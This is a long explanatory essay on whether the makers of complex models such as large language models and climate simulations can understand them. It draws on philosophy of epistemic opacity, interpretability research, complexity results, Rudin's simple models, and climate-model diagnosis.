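# Complex models as black boxes to their own makers, and what local perturbation can reveal about them

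## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A model is a rule that turns inputs into an output. A climate simulation turns a starting state of the air and ocean into temperatures decades later. A credit model turns facts about a borrower into a score, and a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, turns a stretch of text into a guess at what comes next. People write some models by hand, as equations and code. Others come from training, in which a computer adjusts many numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. When either kind of model grows large, its builders often say they do not understand how it arrives at its results.

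Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a prominent version of the claim in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He compared making such a system to growing a plant. The makers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species and puts up a trellis, but the mechanism inside forms without anyone designing it. Ruthenis (2023) put the claim more bluntly in *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, posted on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. Ruthenis granted that researchers know how training proceeds and how the architectures work, but said they don't know the specific algorithms that a trained model carries out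 when it runs.

Many others agree. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) presented the claim to a general audience as "indisputable truth". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who have conceded the point. It also records a dissent from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and a partner at the firm later admitted that the claim was false.

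So the builders mostly mean what they say. But their statement tends to combine three claims, and evidence for any one of them doesn't settle the others.

- It holds of every complex model. Neither Amodei nor Ruthenis goes that far. Amodei contrasts generative AI with ordinary software, where a video-game character speaks a line because a person programmed the line in. The universal version needs an argument that also covers simulations written by hand.
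- It holds of the makers. Nobody is surprised when a bank's customer cannot explain the bank's credit model. The makers have the code and every number in it, and they can run the model as often as they like.
- What the makers lack is understanding, and they already have access. When Amodei looks inside a model he sees "vast matrices of billions of numbers". He can read all of them.

### Inputs, parameters, and the local and the global

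A model is a function f(x₁, …, x_d) that takes d inputs and returns an output. Its parameters are the numbers inside the function that stay fixed while the inputs vary. In a toy credit rule f = 2x₁ − 3x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is debt, the parameters are 2 and −3. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to Scientific American. Whether a number counts as a parameter or an input depends on how someone is using the model. A climate modeller who reruns a simulation with a different value for one parameter is treating that parameter as an input.

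A statement about f is local if it concerns only inputs close to one chosen input, and global if it concerns all the inputs the model may receive. For example, "For this borrower, one more unit of debt lowers the score by 3" is local, while "More debt always lowers the score" is global. Anyone who knows that the toy rule is linear can infer the second statement from the first, because the slope is the same everywhere, but someone who doesn't know the rule's shape would be guessing.

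### Sealed boxes and open ones

People use "black box" for two different situations. In one, the owner of a system hides its workings, and outsiders see only its inputs and outputs. In the other, the workings are open to inspection, but nobody can follow them.

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity in spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems. Companies and states keep some algorithms secret on purpose. Some people cannot read code. And some opacity arises from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which people use them. Disclosure ends secrecy, and training or a hired expert makes up for missing skill, but these remedies do little about the third source, since experts with full access still report not understanding the system. Makers have both the access and the skill, so whatever keeps them from understanding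 their own models must be of this third kind.

In a footnote to *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, Ruthenis anticipated an objection to the phrase by calling models black boxes "relative to us". He compared researchers to someone who watches an encrypted computation without the key. The training algorithm, by contrast, works directly on every number in the model, which is one reason some writers prefer to call networks white boxes. The qualifier "relative to us" therefore matters, and philosophers had made it part of the definition years earlier.

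### Opacity as a relation between a process and a person

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys supplied the standard definitions with computer simulations in mind. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009), he treated opacity as a relation between a process, a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly those that bear on whether and why to accept the result. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person, given their nature, could not come to know them all.

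Humphreys thought that simulations meet the stronger definition. Most run computations too fast and intricate for people to retrace or understand in practice, even if a group divides the work. He dated the change to the 1940s, when scientists first let machines carry out the steps from theory to application. If he is right, scientists had relied on processes they could not follow for some eighty years before Amodei's essay, which casts doubt on its word "unprecedented". Trained networks may still be new in a narrower and more defensible sense, because nobody wrote the procedure they follow.

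Humphreys had described the opposite condition, transparency, in a 2004 book. Greif quotes the definition in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. A process is transparent to a person who can break what happens between inputs and outputs into modular steps, each methodologically acceptable both alone and in combination with the others. The requirement about combination matters because a person might approve every line of a program individually and still have no grounds for approving what the lines do together.

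Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, found a weak spot in the 2009 definition's phrase "epistemically relevant elements". If the elements are large, such as the state of the simulated system at each moment, there are few enough for a scientist to inspect in the output, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This fits the makers' complaint better, because Amodei and Ruthenis want to know why the model gives the answer it gives and are not worried about unchecked sums.

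Beisbart's phrase "to the degree" marks another departure. Read literally, Humphreys's definition puts a person who has missed one relevant element in the same position as a person who knows none. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2024), argues that opacity varies with the person, the time and the process, and that people can sometimes lower it. Essential opacity then becomes a floor, a level below which a given kind of knower cannot go. His example is a pendulum of length L swinging at angle θ under gravity g:

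d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

This equation has no solution in elementary functions, so a modeller would normally have a computer step through it numerically. For small swings, however, sin θ is nearly equal to θ. With that substitution the equation becomes linear, and anyone with the standard mathematics can derive the answer on paper:

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t)

San Pedro counts the second route as fully transparent, though he considers the objection that the opacity has only moved into the expert knowledge that justified the substitution. Replacing sin θ with θ also limits the model to small swings. At a tenth of a radian (about six degrees), θ exceeds sin θ by less than 0.2 per cent, but at one radian it does so by about 19 per cent. The modeller therefore has a transparent model only of the pendulum near rest.

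All of these accounts tie opacity to the limits of some knower. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from those limits nor changes with them, and so cannot be explained by them. A human maker is in much the same practical position on either view, but the views imply different remedies. If opacity comes from a mismatch between the process and the knower, then better training, more time or a cleverer assistant might reduce it. Where Alvarado is right, only a different process would help.

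Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines a process as opaque if the responsible person cannot survey its steps in a timely manner. Under this definition, a model that a team could work out in ten years is still opaque to an official who has to decide on Friday.

### Four things that "understanding a model" can mean

Machine learning researchers have a test that is easier to apply than Humphreys's. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) considers a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In practice, the person must be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. People may set different limits on what is reasonable, but human capacity is so limited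 that these can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. At one multiplication per second, a single pass through a hundred billion parameters would take more than three thousand years, which exceeds any reasonable limit.

Whether a model passes the test depends on its size, whatever its type. Lipton points out that a linear formula with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions), can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The test can also be applied either to a single prediction or to the whole model. A full tree twenty questions deep has over a million end points, but any single prediction passes through only twenty questions, so a person could work out one output in a minute or so without understanding the whole tree.

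Researchers can measure simulatability, at least for small models. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured it as the share of multiple-choice questions about a formula's output that people answered correctly. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the notion, limiting the depth of the decision trees in its experiments to keep them simulatable.

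Simulatability is only part of what people mean by understanding, which causes much of the disagreement over the makers' claim. One commenter objected that, by the standard in Ruthenis's post, nobody understands the weather or rocket exhaust either. Engineers cannot steer burning exhaust, but they can redesign the rocket. Ruthenis answered that many people are comfortable with AI because they assume somebody fully comprehends it, and that comparing it to the weather would not reassure them. Both can be right, because people use "understanding" to mean at least four different abilities.

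Long experience can be enough to predict a model's outputs, even without any knowledge of its internals. The same commenter predicted that any language model that is good at chess will turn out to have had a lot of chess in its training data. That prediction doesn't require examining the model's internals.

Or a person may be able to derive the outputs from the parts, the ability that Lipton's test and Humphreys's modular steps concern. Knowing what the parts mean does not make the outputs easy to predict. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. On this account, its engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant, but they could not have predicted its moves without running it or doing its calculations themselves. If they could, they would have been able to beat Kasparov on their own.

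Knowing why a model succeeds is another kind of knowledge, because the reason may lie outside the model. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, so more of them survived. A person could trace every calculation in the model without learning how hospitals treated these patients.

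The same case shows what it means to know when a model will fail. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who needed care most urgently, asthmatic patients would have received less of it, and the model would have been wrong about exactly those patients. Knowing when a model will fail is probably the ability that matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on it. Lipton makes the related point that trust depends on which examples a model gets right as well as on how many.

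Amodei says that he has no idea "at a specific or precise level" why a system chooses one word over another, meaning that he cannot derive the output from the parts. Ruthenis reports the same thing. The dangers Amodei goes on to describe, such as harmful behaviour that nobody predicted or errors that nobody can bound, are mostly about not knowing when the model will fail. The two problems are connected, but the connection has to be argued for, and a partial method might help predict failures without helping anyone derive outputs from the parts.

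A person who cannot follow the whole calculation can still change one input slightly, run the model again and compare the two outputs. This takes only two runs and no knowledge of the model's parts, and it shows something definite about how the model behaves near the original input.

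## Why many interacting inputs defeat human comprehension

Two runs leave nearly everything else about the model unknown, and nobody can fill in the rest simply by making more runs. Even a modest number of inputs produces too many combinations to try. The usual argument that people cannot fully understand complex models starts from this fact, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A person fully comprehends a model only if they have a description of it that is right for every input and short enough for them to survey.
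2. When inputs interact, the effect of one depends on the values of others, so the cases that a description has to cover multiply with each added input.
3. Nothing guarantees that any short description covers all those cases faithfully.
4. So a person cannot comprehend the whole model.

The premises don't establish that people can't comprehend complex models. Even if nothing guarantees that a model has a short and faithful description, it might still have one that a person could understand. To conclude that a particular model is incomprehensible, someone has to show that it has no such description, and a conclusion about all complex models requires showing this for every one of them.

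### Counting the cases

Suppose a model has 100 inputs, each either yes (1) or no (0). That gives 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of inputs that might interact, and 161,700 triples. The number of possible combinations of answers is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that ran the model a billion times a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Even a tiny black-and-white picture, ten pixels wide and ten pixels high, has 100 yes-or-no inputs.

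Now suppose the model is additive, meaning that each input contributes a fixed amount and the model adds up the contributions:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

A model that adds a fixed weight to its output for each of 100 inputs that is switched on accepts 1.27 × 10³⁰ input combinations, but its 100 weights describe it completely. Switching on input 17 always adds the weight w₁₇, whatever the other inputs are. An outsider who knew that the model had this form could recover all the weights in 100 runs by switching on one input at a time.

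Interactions take this away. Take a credit score with two inputs, where x₁ means that the borrower has a guarantor and x₂ that the borrower has missed a payment:

f = 5x₁ − 20x₂ + 12x₁x₂

A missed payment lowers the score by 20 points without a guarantor and by 8 points with one, so no single number describes its effect. If every pair among 100 inputs can interact, a full description takes 5,050 numbers (100 for the single inputs and 4,950 for the pairs). If inputs can interact in groups of any size, it can take as many as 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, which is no shorter than a table listing the output for every combination.

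Even so, interaction alone doesn't make a model incomprehensible. Suppose a rule outputs 1 when an odd number of its 100 inputs are yes, and 0 otherwise. Every input interacts with every other. Switching input 17 from no to yes raises the output in exactly half of the cases and lowers it in the other half, depending on the remaining 99 inputs. Yet one short sentence is enough to describe the rule, however complicated these interactions are.

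 What defeats a person is interaction that follows no pattern they could use to shorten the description.

Most possible rules are like that. There are 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ yes-or-no rules on 100 inputs, and so few short descriptions that more than half of the rules have none even two bits shorter than the full table. But this applies to rules picked at random, whereas any model people build has to fit on a computer. A model with a hundred billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰ entries in a full table. Its makers therefore already have a faithful and heavily compressed description of it, but that description would fill about a hundred million printed pages, and they would need a far shorter one to understand the model.

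The Kolmogorov complexity of a model is the length of the shortest program that computes it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than this must contain some error. The result is nearly true by definition, since an explanation that reproduced every output would itself be a program for the model. It also doesn't establish how large the error must be, and a person might accept a small one. The model's makers can't calculate this minimum length either, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general.

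*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) derives a similar limit from the world that the model predicts. A model that predicts as well as possible must match the true pattern of outcomes, so a complete and faithful explanation of it cannot be shorter than the shortest description of that pattern. The paper presents this as the naive version of its argument because it does not clearly relate the length of an explanation to the quality of the predictions. A slightly less accurate model might be much simpler.

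### How much people can handle

To test how many interacting variables a person can consider at once, psychologists asked participants to interpret graphs of statistical interactions (*How many variables can humans process?*, 2005). The task suits the question because nobody can split an interaction into parts and deal with them one by one. In a four-way interaction, for example, the effect of A depends on B, the extent of that dependence depends on C, and all of this changes with D. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Professor Halford, who led the team, said that all the levels were logically possible but that the evidence suggested they were "not cognitively manageable" (University of Queensland, 2005).

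People often group several variables into one concept, which psychologists call chunking. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies the same theory of mental load to a planning task, describes a drawback. Velocity relates distance to time, but a driver can treat it as a single quantity, the position of a pointer on a dial. While doing so, the driver loses access to the relation between distance and time, and cannot tell from the dial how the speed would change if the same distance took longer. So chunking works well when the rest of the problem depends only on the chunk's overall value. If inputs inside one chunk interact separately with inputs inside another, the person has to consider the individual inputs again.

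People also struggle with models much smaller than those engineers call complex. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to run models by hand. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums converted into probabilities) and neural networks with three units per layer. None had more than five inputs, and the researchers made up the data so that outside knowledge would not help. After working out one output, participants had to give the output for a slightly changed input. As the number of operations rose, they took longer and made more mistakes, and they could not manage the largest networks. The number of operations depends on both a model's size and how its inputs interact, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

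A larger set of experiments isolates the effect of model size by using only additive models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople, recruited online, predicted apartment prices in New York. Most had help from a linear model that used either two features of the apartment (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Comparison groups in the first two experiments had no model. Some of the people with a model saw its coefficients, and the others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded price, so that only the presentation of the model differed.

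In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those who had a model guessed its prediction, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. People who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no coefficients. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices showed the same pattern, although the researchers had not planned the eight-feature comparison in advance.

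Seeing the coefficients did not help people catch the model's mistakes either. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who could not. The difference vanished in a third experiment, where 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in a fourth experiment with 800 people, but disappeared when participants were warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients overloaded people with information.

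None of the models in the study contained an interaction, yet people had trouble with eight additive terms. Size alone therefore makes a model harder to understand, at least for laypeople doing a short task for a dollar or two. The model's worst error came from a missing interaction, since the value of a third bathroom depends on how many bedrooms there are.

More features don't impair every kind of judgement. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested whether people could use explanations that scored each input's importance to pick the more accurate model. The number of features had no detectable effect (an estimate of 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.03 to 0.06). Judging which model is better is a different skill from guessing a model's output, so additional features could hinder one without hindering the other.

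### Questions that are hard for computers too

The makers of a model have years to study it and computers to help them, so experiments on hurried laypeople reveal little about their position. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked instead how much work a computer needs to answer questions about a model's decisions. They illustrate the questions with a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers:

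- A *minimum change* is the smallest edit that would reverse the decision, such as deleting two formulas and adding a better motivation.
- A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts that settles the decision whatever else is true. For instance, the model might reject any paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points.
- *Counting completions* means fixing some facts and counting how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance. An author might learn that the model accepts only one in twenty papers that do not cite the journal.

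The comparison covered three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. A linear threshold rule adds up the weights of the inputs that are yes, and outputs yes if the total reaches a cut-off. A decision diagram is a flow chart of questions about the inputs, in which no question appears twice on any route. A decision tree is a special case of this. A multilayer network passes weighted sums through several layers of simple units.

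| Question about a model | Linear threshold rule | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse this decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer inputs settle the decision? | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
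| With some inputs fixed, how many completions give a yes? | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

A polynomial-time method is one whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which usually makes it practical. Nobody has found such a method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. The #P-complete problems are the hard counting problems.

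In a linear threshold rule, a computer can rank the inputs by how far changing each one would move the total towards the cut-off, change the top k, and check whether the decision flips. This works because the effects add up. In a neural network, the effect of changing one input can depend on the others, so the best single changes may not make the best combination. There are more than 75 million ways to choose five inputs out of 100, and known methods cannot always avoid searching through such combinations.

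The last row is more surprising. A hundred weights and a cut-off completely describe a linear threshold rule, yet counting exactly how many cases it accepts is as hard, by this measure, as it is for a network. The weights add, but the cut-off makes the yes or no depend on all of them together. A person can therefore have a complete description of a model and still be unable to answer a simple question about it. A computer can approximate the count efficiently for a linear rule but, under standard assumptions, not for a network.

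These worst-case results imply that no method answers the hard questions quickly for every network, if the standard beliefs about complexity are right. A particular network may still be easy to analyse. To prove the first result for networks, Barceló and colleagues encoded a difficult graph problem in a network, and a trained network may not resemble that one. For example, a network with a billion weights might ignore all its inputs but one. Every question in the table would then have an easy answer, but someone would first have to discover that the network ignores the other inputs.

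A problem that is easy for a computer can also be hopeless for a person. A computer can quickly answer three of the four questions about a decision diagram with ten million branches, but nobody could comprehend the diagram. Barceló and colleagues say that they studied explanations of single decisions and that their measure does not define human understanding. Their results still support the third premise in its modest form, that the makers of a large network have no guarantee of being able to answer even narrow questions about it.

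### Does the argument hold for every complex model?

In *Looking inside machine learning black boxes*, the programmer Julia Evans describes working with logistic regressions that had about 20 coefficients, which she could check by eye. With millions of inputs, she writes, such models become very difficult to understand. But because they are additive, each coefficient means the same thing in every case, and a person can look up how any input affects the total. That person still knows the form of the whole model, even though they can't simulate it as Lipton's test of simulatability requires.

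Evans also describes a model with many interactions that was easier to work with than it looked. It was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, and it took up tens of megabytes. Colleagues who asked why it had made a choice often got no real answer. Then a colleague wrote a tool that listed the conditions each tree had applied for a single prediction. From that list, Evans could often tell why the forest had made its choice, or suspect a problem in the training data, though the forest as a whole remained too big to read.

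Formally verified software is a stronger counterexample. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs on a machine may do. Although it isn't a model, it turns inputs into outputs through many interacting parts, so the premises apply equally to it. Its developers proved that the code always follows an abstract specification of how the kernel should behave. If their assumptions hold, no input can make it crash or perform an unsafe operation.

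According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the seL4 kernel, the original proof covered 7,500 lines of C code and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages. People wrote it by hand and a computer checked it. The whole project, including design and code, took about 25 person-years. The project's proofs now extend to the binary code the processor runs, and it also has security theorems. The proofs still rely on assumptions, and in its FAQ the project advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about those instead.

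Nobody holds 3,500 pages of proof in mind, so by the first premise nobody fully comprehends why the kernel is correct. Yet its developers know something about its behaviour on every possible input, so a person can have global knowledge of a property they care about without grasping the whole system. Gaining that knowledge took about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. It also required a written specification of correct behaviour and a kernel designed with the proof in mind. The makers of a trained model usually have neither, and nobody has a comparable specification for recognising a cat or giving good advice.

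### Choosing a simpler model

Another response is to avoid the problem by building something else. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy must come at the expense of interpretability. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, and which takes in more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS learned a rival from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these holds:

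- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

A three-line rule that predicts no arrest unless one of its conditions is met had similar rates of correct predictions and of both kinds of error to COMPAS on the Broward County data. This shows that COMPAS's more than a hundred extra factors added little accuracy. But COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could interpret the model if the company published it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a three-line rule can match a model too complicated to follow.

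*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that a single small decision tree predicts outcomes in a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO with about 72 per cent accuracy. The best black-box methods, including deep learning, have comparable accuracy on the same data.

Rudin's explanation for why simple models so often perform nearly as well as the best ones starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. The nearly best models form a region in the space of all models. If that region is large, and simple models can closely approximate complicated ones, then the region probably contains a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which researchers can prove that such a model exists before they look for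 it. According to a rule of thumb in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the region is probably large if very different algorithms all perform about equally well on a dataset.

Noise in the data makes the region larger. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recalls a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could read the simpler model, so their comments helped her team find faults in the data, which improved the predictions.

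This is good evidence that some makers don't need the models they fail to understand. Rudin's argument therefore changes what makers ought to build, but it doesn't weaken the premises about comprehension, because it doesn't help anyone understand those models. Two models can be equally accurate and make different predictions about particular people, so someone who understands the three rules still doesn't know how COMPAS scores a given defendant.

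Rudin acknowledges that the argument also has a limit. "Unimaginably complex" neural networks dominate computer vision and language processing. She attributes this to a lack of noise, because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, which leaves less room for many equally good models. For images, she suggests a partial remedy: a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But a deep network still computes the resemblance, so a person can see which parts matched but not fully why.

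Her explanation fits language less well. She defines a problem as noisy if the same input can have different correct outputs. Predicting the next word is noisy in this sense, because the same opening words can continue in many ways, yet nobody has found a simple model that rivals the large ones. Language probably fails her other condition, that simple models can closely approximate complicated ones. They often can for a table of ages and prior offences, but decades of attempts suggest that they can't for raw text.

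The argument that people cannot comprehend any complex model depends mainly on the premise that such models have no short, faithful description, which is stronger than the premise people usually state. If complexity just means having many interacting inputs, the argument fails, because a rule that checks whether an odd number of inputs are on has as much interaction as any model could have and takes one sentence to describe. If complexity means having no short, faithful description, the claim is true almost by definition. For the large language models that prompted the claim, nobody has found such a description or proved that none exists. Their makers can truthfully say that they do not comprehend the whole model, but the evidence does not show that they cannot.

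## Simulations written by hand: the case of climate models

People wrote every line of today's climate models, but philosophers of science have disagreed since at least 2010 about whether climate scientists understand them. This disagreement bears on Amodei's contrast between generative AI and ordinary software, which suggests that writing a program is enough to understand it.

### How people build a climate model

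A global climate model divides the air and ocean into a grid of cells and stores numbers for each cell, such as temperature, wind and humidity. Equations from physics, including the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids, say how fast those numbers change. The computer uses them to move every cell forward by a short time step, and then does it again. In its simplest form, the rule for heat carried along by a steady wind is:

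new Tᵢ = Tᵢ − (u·Δt/Δx) · (Tᵢ − Tᵢ₋₁)

Here Tᵢ is the temperature of a cell, Tᵢ₋₁ that of its upwind neighbour, u the wind speed, Δt the time step and Δx the width of a cell. With a wind of 10 metres per second, half-hour steps and cells 100 kilometres wide, u·Δt/Δx is 0.18, so each step moves a cell's temperature 18 per cent of the way towards its neighbour's. Anyone can check that line by hand, but with 30 layers of air, a computer would apply it about 2.7 trillion times to simulate a century, which is the kind of opacity Humphreys had in mind.

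Most clouds are much smaller than a grid cell, so the grid equations can't represent them. Modellers add parameterizations, which are sub-models that estimate the combined effect of small processes on a whole cell. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin, 2023) says that these vary in complexity and may be supported by observations or come from theory. Modellers then tune the model, adjusting parameters or whole components until the output fits the observations better. Each group tunes its model somewhat differently, and knowledge of how it did so mostly stays at its institution.

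Modellers rarely write a model from scratch. O'Loughlin mentions a 1990s comparison that included four models descended from the same code. A scientist may therefore work on a model that contains decisions made by people who left long ago.

### Why it is hard to blame one part

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that this way of building models makes it extremely difficult or even impossible to say how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole. They call the ability to do so "analytic understanding."

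Lenhard and Winsberg's argument starts from the fact that the parts of a climate model interact while it runs. Clouds change how much sunlight reaches the sea, the sea's temperature changes how much water evaporates, and evaporation changes the clouds. O'Loughlin quotes their description of this as "the interaction of the modules—not the interaction of the results of the modules". Scientists can't test the clouds and the ocean separately and work out from the results how they will behave together. Lenhard and Winsberg call this fuzzy modularity.

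Modellers also adjust the parts to one another. They build and test each new parameterization inside the model as it stands, so it can end up compensating for errors elsewhere. A toy model with made-up numbers shows what this does to the evidence. Suppose that warming equals a model's sensitivity multiplied by the net push on the climate, where greenhouse gases push towards warming and aerosols (fine particles in the air) push towards cooling:

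- Model A has a sensitivity of 0.5, a greenhouse push of 3 and an aerosol push of 1, so it gives 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1 degree of past warming.
- Model B has a sensitivity of 1, a greenhouse push of 3 and an aerosol push of 2, so it gives 1 × (3 − 2) = 1 degree.

If the world has warmed by one degree, both models fit. But if the greenhouse push doubles to 6, A predicts 2.5 degrees of warming and B predicts 4. If the true aerosol push is 1, correcting that part of B makes its fit worse, because B then gives 2 degrees of past warming. The overall fit doesn't show which part of a model is wrong, and correcting the wrong part can make the fit worse.

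Some adjustments are kludges, a programmer's word for inelegant fixes that work but that people may not understand well. A kludge improves the current model on the measures people are currently using. Other code may come to depend on it. Lenhard and Winsberg borrow the philosopher William Wimsatt's term "generative entrenchment" for the way early choices, even those made without a principled reason, constrain later ones.

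They conclude that climate models face a form of confirmation holism, meaning that evidence counts for or against the model as a whole and is hard to divide among its parts. They also expect different models to keep producing different forecasts.

Lenhard (2018), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, extends the argument to complex simulations in general. He claims that parameterization, tuning and kludging are to some extent inevitable in building them, and that these practices erode the separation between modules. A simulation that starts out modular would then tend to become less so as people improve it, making it harder to validate one module at a time.

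### The models that ran too hot

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In a global climate model, it emerges from how clouds, ice, water vapour and everything else respond, and is not an input. This makes it a good test of whether scientists can trace a model's result to one of its parts.

Several models had a sensitivity above the expected range in the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), in which modelling groups run their models under common conditions. One was the Community Earth System Model 2 (CESM2), from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. Its developers reported a sensitivity of about 5.3 °C in 2019, when the usual range was 1.5 to 4.5 °C. O'Loughlin notes that, oddly, some of the models that were too sensitive were also more realistic than others.

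Scientists at the centre had already investigated a related problem. When they gave the model new data on emissions, its surface temperatures came out too high. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the main problem was in the components that produce clouds, since cloud formation depends on aerosols.

An ice-age simulation then exposed a more specific fault, as O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues describe in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (2025). In 2021, Zhu and colleagues used CESM2 to simulate the Last Glacial Maximum, a period much colder than today, and the simulation became unstable. The previous version of the model did not have this problem. When scientists restored the older scheme for cloud microphysics (the formation of droplets and ice crystals), the model behaved as expected. They also corrected erroneous settings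 for particle concentrations. The standard CMIP simulations had not revealed that the model was too sensitive.

This is progress in finding a cause, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists can never trace a problem to one part of a model. Swapping one scheme while leaving the rest alone showed that the new scheme made the difference in that model. It didn't show that the scheme would cause the same problem in a different model, or that no other part contributed. O'Loughlin and colleagues accept that cloud schemes interact with other components, and that it may be hard to explain fully how a whole model arrives at a high sensitivity.

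There may not even be a single correct way to divide a change in a model's output among the parts that caused it. Suppose an output is the product of two components, each starting at 1, and a new version doubles one and triples the other. The output rises from 1 to 6. Doubling the first alone would add 1 and tripling the second alone would add 2, so the other 2 units of the increase appear only when both change. Lenhard and Winsberg ask how much each part contributes, and when parts interact like this, the answer depends on how someone chooses to divide those 2 units.

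### How often scientists trace an error

O'Loughlin similarly complains that it is unclear what would count as analytic understanding, since a sceptic could always ask whether clouds caused all of an error or only half of it. By that standard, nobody could ever diagnose an error, and studying what climate scientists do would be pointless.

He thinks looking is worthwhile. In 1995 Gleckler and colleagues studied 15 atmospheric models and calculated how much heat the ocean would have to carry to balance each one. In some, heat flowed the wrong way, northwards across much of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected the clouds, because earlier work had found that models differed in how their clouds affected radiation. They replaced the models' cloud effects with values based on observations and repeated the calculation, and the heat no longer flowed the wrong way. The diagnosis was coarse, because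 they hadn't examined the cloud scheme inside each model, but they had put it to a test that it could have failed.

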